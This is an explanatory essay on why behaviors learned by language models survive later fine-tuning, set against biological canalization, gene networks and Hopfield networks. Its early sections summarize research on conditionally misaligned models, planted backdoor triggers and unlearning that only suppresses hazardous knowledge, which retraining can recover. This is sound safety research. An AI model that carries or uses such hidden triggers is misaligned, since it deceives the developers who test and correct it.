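# Canalization and why learned behaviors resist removal by later fine-tuning

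## What does it mean for later training to remove a behavior?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn in stages. A long first stage gives a model most of its knowledge, and shorter later stages shape its behavior, such as its tone and which requests it refuses. Developers also use later training to remove unwanted behaviors, by training the model on examples of good behavior until it passes their tests. Sometimes the unwanted behavior stays away, but sometimes it returns when a prompt contains a particular cue or after a little more training.

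Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and the harmful answers almost vanished on the standard test questions. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the earlier training data, 0.41% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. That rate is low, and the harmful answers came mainly from two of the eight test questions, but a developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the problem was gone.

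In biology, canalization is the tendency of a developing system to reach the same outcome despite changes in its genes or surroundings. In neural networks, it would mean that some behaviors persist because they barely change even when later training alters the relevant parts of the network. This differs from explanations in which the training put little pressure on the behavior, the behavior gave way and later came back, or too much else in the model depends on it.

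Whether persistence is good depends on whether the behavior is wanted. A developer who teaches a model to refuse to help with weapons, and then trains it on accounting, wants the model to keep refusing but wants a planted fault to disappear.

### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training changes these weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and they hold everything the model has learned, with no separate set of weights for French or for politeness. A bad habit is hard to remove because there is no separate part to delete.

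A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, if the text is "The capital of Peru is Lima" and the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that token is 0.69. With a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01.

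The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate. In the simplest version, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training repeats this for each batch of examples.

The gradient comes only from the examples in the batch. If changing a weight would not affect the loss on those examples, its gradient is zero and this procedure does not change it, whatever that weight does on other inputs. When the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient is small because there is little loss left to reduce.

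### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of treating a user's request. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the two objectives, which are nearly the same. Both train the model to give the next token a high probability, but supervised fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has no answer to copy, so it writes its own attempts. A human preference or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

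The stages differ greatly in size. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) documents the whole sequence for a model with 375 billion weights. Pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, and "mid-training" used 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. The team then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies for five kinds of work, merged them, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which most developers do before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about 2% as many as pretraining and mid-training combined. Everything after mid-training took 13.3 days.

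Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Two forms matter for whether old behavior survives. Full-weight fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a table of weights W, where B and A are two thin tables, r is their width (the rank) and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full-weight fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learns as well as full-weight fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and in reinforcement learning, but falls behind when the data exceed what the added tables can hold.

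LoRA often disturbs less of what a model has already learned than full-weight training does. In one reinforcement-learning comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about seven times less. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that faults triggered by a cue often survive later training with LoRA, while full-weight training overwrites more of them. LoRA can also preserve useful skills. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small language model that learned several tasks in turn lost 19.9 points of accuracy on the earlier ones under full-weight fine-tuning and 0.6 under LoRA. But the LoRA version ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%.

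The gap between the two methods also depends on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows that, with a low enough learning rate, full-weight fine-tuning can beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Saying that a behavior "survived fine-tuning" therefore means little without specifying the kind of fine-tuning, how long it lasted and the learning rate.

### Backdoors, model organisms and unlearning

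A training distribution is the range of examples used in training and how often each kind appears. Models pick up its accidental regularities without being told to. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a harmful answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

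When someone sets up such a link on purpose, the result is a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but in some training examples the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the training answer agrees with the user. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, unless the question begins with that phrase. A working backdoor of this kind fires on nearly all prompts with the trigger and leaves accuracy on other prompts unchanged at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find it.

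It's hard to study how to remove a fault without knowing whether the model has it, so researchers plant backdoors. A model organism is a model given a known fault so that researchers can test ways of detecting or removing it. The term comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in a similar way. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend measuring how often the behavior occurs on prompts with the trigger and on matched prompts without it. A high rate on both would mean that the model had learned to behave that way with or without the trigger. They also warn that planting a fault can damage the model's general abilities, which makes the model a poor stand-in for a real one.

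Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the usual standard of success: the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model this way is far too expensive, so researchers mostly test whether the unwanted knowledge is gone, and such tests can mislead, as discussed earlier.

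### Suppression, removal and the cost of recovery

When a model stops showing a behavior in tests, later training may have either suppressed the behavior or removed it. A suppressed behavior no longer appears, but what produces it remains in the model, so it can easily be brought back. After removal, the model is no closer to the behavior than one that never learned it. Some methods aim only at suppression, which the survey *SoK* (2025) treats as the pragmatic choice because true removal may require changing every weight, can make the model less useful, and is hard to guarantee.

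Suppose models A and B both recommend one brand of car whatever the question, and after corrective training each does so in 0 of 1,000 test answers. If we then train both on examples of the old habit, A recovers it after 10 examples and B after 10,000. Model C, which never had the habit, also needs 10,000 examples to learn it, so the corrective training removed the habit from B but only suppressed it in A.

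The test could not tell A from B because it cannot distinguish between very low probabilities. A behavior with a probability of one in a hundred thousand and one with a probability of one in a trillion will both almost certainly score zero in 1,000 answers, and even a behavior with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of doing so. The test also measures only outputs, and a small change near the output can suppress a behavior while leaving the mechanism that produces it intact. Retraining tests whether that mechanism remains. A few gradient steps will restore the behavior if only a small change is suppressing it, but not if the model has to build it again.

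Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that a score near the floor is a poor predictor of how fast a model will learn a skill. They withheld the training signal for single skills, later restored it, and recorded how much training each model then needed. When they compared pairs of models that scored close to the floor, the starting score correctly predicted which would learn faster in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. An estimate based on how far each model's general training had progressed was correct for 85%.

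They also actually ran the comparison between A and C. Some of their chess models had learned to answer a check legally and then lost the skill, in some cases through deliberate unlearning. Others had read the same kind of games but never received a training signal on replies to check. From the same starting score, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to reach the target. The models that had lost the skill had therefore kept something, so this was suppression by the definition above. The result was weaker for grammatical agreement in ordinary web text, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, though there the unlearning had never reduced the skill to the untaught level.

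Model C is needed to interpret A's quick return to the habit. If C had picked up the habit after 12 examples, A's return after 10 would show only that the habit is easy to learn. Even the chess models that had never had the skill acquired it with less than 1% of the tokens that a brand-new network needed (3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase), so nearly any behavior a model lacked would look suppressed if the comparison were a brand-new network. The right comparison is a model that lacks this one behavior and is otherwise the same.

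That comparison has given different results on different data. *UNO* (2025) made it with image-generating models, training each for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models then produced the forgotten class less often than a model retrained without it, but on photographs of faces they produced it more often. Each figure comes from a single run, but the models' behavior right after unlearning would not have predicted the difference.

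The amount of retraining needed to recover a removed behavior also varies. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), several unlearning methods brought models to about 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the models regained that knowledge at different speeds under the same retraining. Even the slowest regained it, so the paper claims resistance to recovery, not deletion. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) defines a formal measure of this delay. Its worst case depends on how badly the model now performs on the forgotten data, which a pass rate may capture, and on how hard the relearning problem is for gradient training, which a pass rate does not capture.

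The amount of retraining needed to restore a removed behavior means little unless we also know what data was used. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited models so that they no longer produced a memorized secret. Training on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps, while fifty steps on related text that never mentioned it left its probability below 0.3%. The second result would reassure an owner worried about the secret returning by accident, but not one worried about a deliberate attacker. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered unlearned knowledge without any retraining, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran.

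Removal is still possible. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed suppression turn into something closer to removal within a single training run. They trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, it could still interpret French text, and it recovered the language at once when they put French back into the training data. After that, its internal processing of French deteriorated and relearning became much harder.

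A companion experiment with an artificial grammar showed why forbidden grammar rules disappear from a model's output much faster than from its internal representation. The optimizer used makes each step roughly as large as the learning rate, η, whatever the size of the gradient. If training pushes a weight steadily in one direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the steps are random and partly cancel, it moves only about η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a steady change take 10 times as many steps and a random one 100 times as many. The rules disappeared from the output at the rate expected for a steady change, because training pushed them out. The internal representation that remained decayed at the rate expected for a random change, as noise slowly wore it away.

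These models were small, and the fine-tuning narrowed the training data without teaching anything new. In code-writing models of up to 1.5 billion weights, the same separation appeared only in some cases. Still, Luo and colleagues think it explains why abilities suppressed by fine-tuning or unlearning in larger models can still be drawn out. In their view, the training stopped after the output changed but before the slower decay began.

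## How do living things develop the same way despite disturbance?

Training easily changed the output of the small models that lost their French. Canalization concerns outcomes that barely change when disturbed. C. H. Waddington, a British embryologist, introduced the word in 1942 to explain why wild animals of the same species look so alike, even though they differ in their genes and grow up in different conditions. Almost every wild fruit fly, for example, has the same veins in the same places on its wings. Most mutant strains vary a good deal more than wild animals do. Waddington concluded that normal development absorbs small disturbances, and thought that natural selection had shaped it to do so.

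### Valleys and paths

Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a sloping landscape of hills and valleys. In *Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm*, the ball's position represents the state of a cell, and cells that roll into different valleys become different tissues. The hills keep cells from moving between valleys, so a cell pushed slightly up the side rolls back to the valley floor. Waddington called such a path a chreod. According to *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, he expected a limited number of chreods because cells make discrete choices, such as becoming muscle or nerve, with nothing stable in between.

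Waddington used the word homeorhesis for a developing system's tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, as *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* (Sato, 2018) notes. The more common term, homeostasis, describes a system that holds some quantity constant, as the body does with its temperature. For example, a child whose growth slows during an illness often grows unusually fast afterwards. This is homeorhesis because the child returns to the height they would have reached without the illness, not the height they had before it.

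The picture implies that buffering has a limit. A hard enough push sends the ball over a hill and into another valley, where it stays after the pushing stops. The picture doesn't explain what shapes the hills, but Waddington also drew the landscape from below, with ropes holding the surface in shape and pegs, which represent genes, anchoring the ropes. Since many ropes support each stretch of ground, loosening one hardly changes the valley.

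### The flies that lost a vein

Waddington's *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953) describes the experiment that made the idea famous. He heated fruit-fly pupae to 40°C for four hours, about a day after they formed. In 34% of the flies that emerged, a small vein that crosses the wing was broken or missing. No unheated fly of that strain had this defect. He then bred two lines, one only from heated flies with the defect and the other only from heated flies with normal wings, and heated the pupae in every generation.

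By generation 23, the defect appeared in 97% of heated flies in the first line and 14% in the second. Part of that gap arose because, from generation 5, Waddington heated flies only within the two-hour age range at which the shock worked best. The rate immediately rose in both lines, from 36% to 62% in one and from 18% to 34% in the other. The second line later fell to 7% in generation 16 and rose to 27% five generations later, which Waddington could not explain.

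The important result came from pupae of the first line that he set aside in each generation and did not heat. For 13 generations none of them developed the defect. A few did in generation 14, and 1–2% did by generation 16. He bred from the affected flies and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies lacked a normal vein at ordinary temperatures. The flies now inherited a trait that had first appeared only in response to an unusual environment, which Waddington called genetic assimilation.

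Waddington rejected the idea that the heat had changed the flies' genes to produce the missing vein. A missing vein doesn't help a fly survive heat, and he had picked it arbitrarily from several defects that the treatment caused. The line also responded to selection immediately, so the flies must have differed in relevant genes from the start. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes his later report that assimilation failed when he began with inbred flies, which have few such differences to select.

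Waddington's own explanation was that selection had carved a new valley, leading to a wing without the vein. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes a simpler account that works just as well, in which a fly loses the vein if it has enough of some factor, and heat lowers the amount needed. Suppose the factor averages 100 units across flies, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the threshold is 136 units normally and 104 after heating. Then 34% of heated flies lose the vein, and about 1 unheated fly in 6,000. If selection raises the average to 114, 84% of heated flies and 1.4% of unheated flies lose it, close to what Waddington saw in generation 16. The example ignores the change in the timing of the heat shock. In this account, selection moves the flies closer to fixed thresholds without changing how sensitive their development is.

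Biologists have since repeated the experiment with six separate lines to test the two accounts. If selection had been moving the flies from one valley to another, those partway across should have been unusually easy to disturb. They exposed some flies to a chemical that causes mutations and raised others at different temperatures, but the partly changed lines were no more sensitive than the rest. They also found that many genes had each contributed a little, which fits the threshold account. According to Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found that new mutations arising during such an experiment can also drive assimilation.

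So Waddington's best-known experiment is strong evidence that populations carry hidden genetic differences, but it only weakly supports canalization itself. Demonstrating canalization requires measuring how sensitive development is to disturbance.

### Measuring sensitivity

Low sensitivity to genes and surroundings is easy to confuse with low variation, and a short formula shows the difference. Let x be something that varies between individuals, such as the amount of a protein, and let the trait be f(x). Close to the average value m, the curve f is nearly a straight line:

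f(x) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m)

Here f′(m) is the slope at m. The first term is the same for everyone, so only the second contributes to the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance of the trait ≈ slope² × variance of x

If x has a variance of 4, the trait's variance is 4 when the slope is 1 and 0.0025 × 4 = 0.01 when the slope is 0.05. The approximation is good as long as the slope doesn't change much over the individuals' range of x.

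Suppose a second population has a slope of 1, and its x has a variance of only 0.01. Its trait also has a variance of 0.01, so the two populations look equally uniform, but the first is canalized and the second is uniform only because x varies so little. We have to disturb them to tell them apart. If something adds 4 to the variance of x in each, the trait's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in the canalized population and from 0.01 to 4.01 in the other. Similarly, if genetically identical mice in identical cages are uniform, we can't tell whether they are canalized until we change their genes or their cages.

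Plasticity is the opposite of canalization, at least when both refer to the same disturbance. A plastic trait responds to the environment, often usefully. For example, some water fleas grow a pointed helmet when the water contains traces of a predator. The helmet depends strongly on those traces but might barely depend on small genetic differences, so calling a trait canalized means little without saying what it is canalized against.

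Sato adds that canalization should show up in a trait's spread, not its average. Hughes and colleagues, whose work Sato describes, counted a type of skin cell in a nematode worm, which normally has 16 of them in each of two rows. A warmer environment alone did not make the count more variable. When they also reduced the activity of one gene, the count began to vary from worm to worm while the average stayed the same, as should happen when buffering is lost. A mutation that gave every worm 14 cells would have changed the count without making it more variable.

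Mathematicians use "canalization" in a narrower sense. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) traces this sense to the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. In Kauffman's models, a gene is either on or off, and a rule sets its next state from the states of the genes that regulate it. The rule is canalizing if one value of one input determines the result regardless of the other inputs. Suppose a gene turns on if A is on, or if B and C are both on. When A is on, B and C make no difference. If we start from a random combination of inputs and flip one at random, the result changes in 5 cases out of 12. Under a rule that turns the gene on when an odd number of inputs are on, every flip changes the result.

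Kadelka reports that almost all the rules are canalizing in 122 such models that biologists built by hand for real gene networks. Among random rules, canalizing ones become rare as the number of inputs grows. This contrast is suggestive, but some of it may reflect how people write rules down, since "A, or both B and C" is easier to state and check than an odd-number rule. In Kadelka's view, the mathematical notion captures only some aspects of Waddington's, which concerned whole developmental paths rather than single rules.

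### A flat stretch in a curve

The formula suggests that buffering might come from the shape of the curve. If a curve is steep in some places and flat in others, individuals on the flat part will look alike without any special mechanism to keep them alike. Green, Fish and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness*, tested this in mice using Fgf8, a gene the face needs to form. By combining altered versions of the gene, they bred nine groups of mice whose average Fgf8 activity ranged from 14% of normal to slightly above normal. They then measured face shape in 156 embryos and 187 newborns.

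Above about 40% of normal activity, the amount of Fgf8 made almost no difference to the face. Below that, the average shape changed sharply, and mice with the same altered genes also began to differ much more from one another. The curve that Green and colleagues fitted has the form

z = L − (L − L₀)e^(−kx)

where z is face shape, x is Fgf8 activity, L is the shape that the curve levels off to, and L₀ is the shape at zero activity. Its slope, (L − L₀)ke^(−kx), shrinks steadily as x grows. With their value of k for embryos, 5.3, the slope at 20% of normal activity is 69 times the slope at 100%. Squaring that, the same small variation in Fgf8 should produce about 4,800 times as much variance in face shape. Total variance rises by far less, because at normal activity nearly all of it comes from other sources.

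Green and colleagues found that genes Fgf8 controls directly respond along a similar curve, with a flat stretch that ends at 40–50% of normal activity. They also tested whether the faces vary because damaging an important gene disrupts other genes, and found no evidence of this. Neither Fgf8 activity nor the activity of other genes across the genome was more variable in the badly affected groups. Differences in the rest of the mice's DNA did not explain the pattern either.

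This is the clearest demonstration of canalization in an animal discussed here, because it measures the disturbance, the response and the slope between them. It also explains why searches for the genes behind ordinary differences in face shape rarely turn up Fgf8, despite its importance. If nearly everyone is on the flat part of the curve, differences in Fgf8 should have little effect on face shape. But the evidence covers only one gene in laboratory mice, and it doesn't explain how the curve came to be flat in the range where normal mice fall.

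### Networks that settle down

Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, asked whether buffering could arise without selection for any particular outcome. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes that switch one another up or down. A table of numbers holds the strength of every connection, with w_ij for the effect of gene j on gene i. Development consists of applying one rule over and over:

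s_i(t + 1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t))

Each gene's next level of activity s_i is a weighted sum of the current levels, passed through an S-shaped function f that keeps it between −1 and 1. Simple artificial neural networks update their units in much the same way. Some gene networks settle into a steady pattern, which counts as the individual's adult form. Individuals whose networks never settle die.

When Siegal and Bergman favored one adult pattern, the networks became less sensitive to mutation within a few hundred generations, as Waddington would have predicted. They then removed that preference and required only that development settle into any steady pattern. The adult patterns drifted widely, but sensitivity to mutation still fell, even when they counted only the mutants that settled. In the most densely connected networks, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73%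 to 95% over 400 generations.

Their paper describes canalization as a possibly inevitable consequence of complex networks, but the structure of a network was not sufficient by itself. Random, densely connected networks were not especially robust before evolution began, and became the most robust only after many generations in which the unstable ones died. The simulations show that selection for stability can quickly produce insensitivity as a by-product.

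### Protein chaperones

Another proposal is that particular molecules do the buffering. A protein has to fold into the right shape to work, and chaperones are proteins that help others fold. In 1998, Rutherford and Lindquist found that impairing a chaperone called Hsp90 in fruit flies produced many kinds of abnormalities, which differed between strains. They suggested that Hsp90 normally keeps slightly faulty proteins working, so the mutations that cause the faults have no visible effect. Under stress, other damaged proteins would occupy the Hsp90, and many hidden mutations would show their effects at once. Researchers have since reported similar results in plants, bacteria and fish.

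Sato also reviews doubts about Hsp90's role as a buffer. Several attempts to find an effect of Hsp90 on specific traits in flies failed. Reducing Hsp90 also activates transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places, so at least some of the abnormalities may come from new mutations rather than old ones. In yeast, Hsp90 appeared to increase the rate of mutation. Many other genes have similar buffering effects. A screen in nematode worms found six other genes whose loss worsened the effects of mutations in many different pathways, and a larger analysis linked hundreds of genes to how much protein levels vary. Chaperones probably do some buffering, but the evidence no longer favors a single master buffer.

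### Does evolution select for buffering?

Almost everyone accepts that development is robust to some disturbances, but there is disagreement about whether natural selection favored the robustness itself. Waddington thought it did, because if an intermediate form is best, anything that keeps offspring close to it should spread.

Evolution could plausibly select for buffering against environmental disturbances, since every individual meets them. This is harder to argue for mutations, because a buffer against them helps only individuals that carry a harmful one. If 1 offspring in 100 does, even a perfect buffer improves average survival by at most 1%, and any small drawback would cancel that. Resistance to mutation may instead be a side effect of selection for resistance to environmental disturbances. Siegal and Bergman cite simulations of RNA molecules by Ancel and Fontana in which selection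 for holding a shape under small disturbances from the surroundings also left the molecules less sensitive to mutation.

Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, found that canalization depends on which level of gene activity selection favors. They simulated networks of six genes, each with activity between 0 and 1, and selected for a particular level in two of them. When the target was 0.5, the two genes reached it but stayed sensitive to mutation. After 10,000 generations, a typical mutation still changed their activity by about 0.08, while the four genes not under selection had become about 20 times less sensitive than those two. When the targets were instead 0 and 1, the selected genes also became strongly canalized.

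In Rünneburger and Le Rouzic's model, genes that are almost fully on or off are the easiest to canalize, because their response curve is nearly flat there. Its slope is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the gene's activity. This product is 0.25 when the gene is half on and 0.0099 when it is 99% on. Because variance scales with the square of the slope, the same variation in inputs produces about 640 times less variance in the 99% case. A gene that is fully on can also accumulate more activators than it needs and then lose one without consequence, but a gene that has to stay half on has neither protection. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic point out that most earlier simulations had selected for the extremes, and so probably overstated how general canalization is. They also found that the density of connections mattered little, whereas Siegal and Bergman had found that it mattered a great deal.

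Simulations alone can't settle whether buffering is a by-product, and Rünneburger and Le Rouzic say there is little evidence that real populations, especially sexual ones, have evolved resistance to mutation. A by-product seems the safer guess for most cases. Buffering that arises from saturating responses or from a filter for stability does not need a history of selection against variation, so it could also appear in systems that never evolved.

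### Hidden variation and its release

Buffering also lets genetic differences build up over generations, because natural selection cannot act on a difference that doesn't alter the organism. Biologists call these differences cryptic variation. They have no visible effect until a change in conditions or genes reveals them. In the earlier formula, if the slope rises from 0.05 to 1 while the variance of x stays at 4, the trait's variance rises from 0.01 to 4, even though no gene has changed except perhaps the one that altered the slope.

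*Channelling Evolution* describes this kind of release in simulated ten-gene networks. Populations with one gene disabled varied much more than populations with intact networks. This resembles the Hsp90 result, but the disabled gene had no special role as a buffer, so losing almost any part of a well-adjusted network may be enough to release variation.

Still, the appearance of hidden variation does not prove that something had been buffering it. In the threshold account of Waddington's flies, heat reveals genetic differences by moving a threshold into the range where the flies differ. Hidden variation can also have effects before a disturbance reveals it. In the six-line repeat of the experiment, flies selected for the missing vein survived less well than flies selected for normal wings even without heat, at least when they were not crowded. The genes involved probably had other effects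 that nobody had been looking for.

A whole body form can stay hidden for much longer than individual differences do. Most of the more than one thousand species in the ant genus *Pheidole* have two kinds of worker, small ones and big-headed soldiers. A few species in the deserts of the southwestern United States and Mexico also have supersoldiers, which have even larger heads and block the nest entrance when army ants attack. Rajakumar, Abouheif and colleagues found a few supersoldier-like ants in wild colonies of a species that doesn't normally produce them. In work published in 2012, they treated larvae of several such species with methoprene, which mimics the hormone that turns larvae into soldiers. Some grew into supersoldiers.

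They concluded from the family tree of the genus that its common ancestor could already produce this form. The species they treated had therefore kept the ability for tens of millions of years without normally using it. At least two other lineages had independently begun using it regularly. By the definitions given earlier, the form had been suppressed rather than removed.

The ability to produce supersoldiers most likely lasted because ordinary soldiers need most of the same genes. Selection for good soldiers kept those genes working, and all that was missing was a high enough dose of hormone at the right time. A separate set of supersoldier genes would have done nothing useful, so it should have collected damaging mutations and decayed long ago. Canalization doesn't explain the ability's survival, because buffering would not have prevented that decay.

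### Entrenchment

Features can also be hard to change because other features depend on them. In the 1970s the Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl used the term "burden" for the number of later structures and functions that rely on a given feature. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a similar idea in the 1980s under the name "generative entrenchment". One example is the notochord, a flexible rod that forms early in every vertebrate embryo. In adult humans little of it remains beyond some material in the discs of the spine. But its signals help organize the developing spinal cord and vertebrae, so an embryo that failed to make one would develop serious defects.

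A change to an early feature is less likely to be harmless when more parts depend on that feature. Suppose the change has a 90% chance of leaving any one dependent part in working order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them still work is about 12% with 20 dependent parts and about 0.5% with 50.

Canalization and entrenchment both keep a feature the same over long periods, but they predict opposite responses to disturbance. A canalized feature hardly changes, while an entrenched one may change easily. The change to an entrenched feature harms the organism, so the altered form leaves no descendants.

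Development can tolerate a partial loss of a gene's activity and still depend on that gene. Mice with half the normal Fgf8 have nearly normal faces, which is canalization, while mice with none die before birth because so much of development relies on it. Kauffman's on-off rules can also make a gene resistant to some changes and sensitive to others. Under the rule "A, or both B and C", when A is on, the gene stays on whatever B and C do. But flipping A changes the result three times in four, while flipping B or C changes it only one time in four. Kadelka therefore expects genes in A's position to be under the tightest evolutionary constraint.

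Vertebrate embryos look most alike somewhat after the earliest steps of development, when the basic body plan is taking shape. The earliest steps themselves differ more. A frog's egg, for example, divides all the way through, while a chick begins as a flat disc on top of the yolk. Entrenchment would suggest that the earliest steps should be the most alike across species, since everything else comes after them. But evolution can evidently alter even a very early step if it still produces what the later steps depend on.

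## Can a trained network be canalized in the same sense?

Models of gene regulation and simple neural networks share an equation. Siegal and Bergman's update rule for genes, which also appears in *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks*, describes a recurrent neural network (one whose units feed back into one another) if we treat genes as units and regulatory effects as weights. Results about how gene networks maintain their adult forms might therefore apply to trained networks, but the shared equation doesn't show that trained networks are canalized.

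### Gene networks as learning systems

The closest neural relative of these models is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. Suppose each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1). To store a pattern a, we set the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = a_i a_j

and add up these values if there are several patterns. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, and the usual summary is that neurons that fire together wire together. Take four units and the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and flip the first unit to −1. The other three units now send it a total input of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which turns it back on. The other units also receive inputs with the right sign, so the network recovers the whole pattern in one step.

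A pattern that the network returns to in this way is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The attractor corresponds to Waddington's valley floor, and the basin to the slopes around it.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) explains why natural selection has much the same effect on connections between genes as Hebb's rule has on connections between neurons. Suppose an animal does best with genes 1 and 2 both on. A mutation that makes gene 2 activate gene 1 more strongly helps to keep gene 1 on, so animals with the mutation leave more offspring. If instead gene 1 should be off whenever gene 2 is on, selection favors mutations that make gene 2 inhibit gene 1. Over many generations, the connections come to reflect which genes were useful together.

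Canalization doesn't require natural selection. Watson and colleagues describe particles joined by springs that weaken slightly under stress. The springs gradually adjust to the forces that repeatedly act on them, which makes the resulting arrangement of particles easier to reach again.

### Memory of past forms

Watson, Wagner and colleagues called this record of past selection "developmental memory" in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014). In their simulations, a gene network that had evolved in several environments could later produce the forms that had suited each one.

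In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested when such a memory forms. They simulated insect-like creatures with four body parts, each with two useful versions, and defined a family of eight well-adapted forms. They selected for only three of the eight, one at a time, over 24 million generations. They then gave the evolved networks random starting levels of gene activity and recorded which adult forms developed.

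When the environment changed every 40,000 generations, the networks produced all three past forms and, less often, three new members of the family. When it changed every two generations, they produced a single compromise form that matched none of the three. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the form that had suited the first environment.

The slowest of these cases is the closest parallel to early training that resists later training. The population spent millions of generations in other environments, yet its members still developed into the first form. A likely reason is that once nearly every starting state leads to the same adult, small mutations in the connections make no visible difference, so selection has nothing to act on.

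Canalization was avoidable, however. Kouvaris and colleagues compare it to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, so they tried standard remedies for overfitting. Adding random noise to the environment only delayed canalization. Penalizing each connection prevented it, and the networks then produced all eight forms after exposure to three of them.

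Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, made the task more realistic by requiring the network to steer a particular embryo to a particular adult as well as keep the adult stable. They measured capacity as the number of embryo–adult pairs a network could handle while the average correlation between intended and actual adults was 0.95. Capacity rose linearly with the number of genes, by 2.4 to 5.9 pairs per 100 genes, and was highest when few genes were active at once. The usual figure for a Hopfield network is 13.8 patterns per 100 units, but that figure uses a different definition of capacity, and the gene network must both reach the right adult and keep it stable.

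A network with spare capacity can store a new pattern during fine-tuning without losing an old one. In Szilágyi and colleagues' networks, forms interfered with one another when they had opposite requirements for the same connection, and performance fell as these conflicts accumulated.

They also evolved networks of 100 genes in three environments, 300 separate times. The networks differed, but on average their connections were positive or negative where theory predicted. The main exception was that most genes evolved to inhibit themselves, possibly because this stops a gene from becoming too active when other connections change. Connections from genes that were off in every embryo and adult drifted because selection never acted on them.

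Szilágyi and colleagues then damaged networks in three ways. Development was very robust to errors in the embryo's starting state, moderately robust to random changes in every connection, and much less robust to the loss of connections. Performance usually fell slowly until the damage passed a critical level, then quickly, as Waddington's picture would suggest. It also fell sooner in networks that stored more forms.

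*Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* treats the ants' hidden supersoldiers as a developmental memory. Szilágyi and colleagues' model suggests why such a memory is easy to revive. The same connections help to store several forms, so selection for the current forms also preserves most of an old one, and changing only a few connections brings it back. This persistence through shared parts is closer to entrenchment than to buffering.

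### Are the weights the genes or the body?

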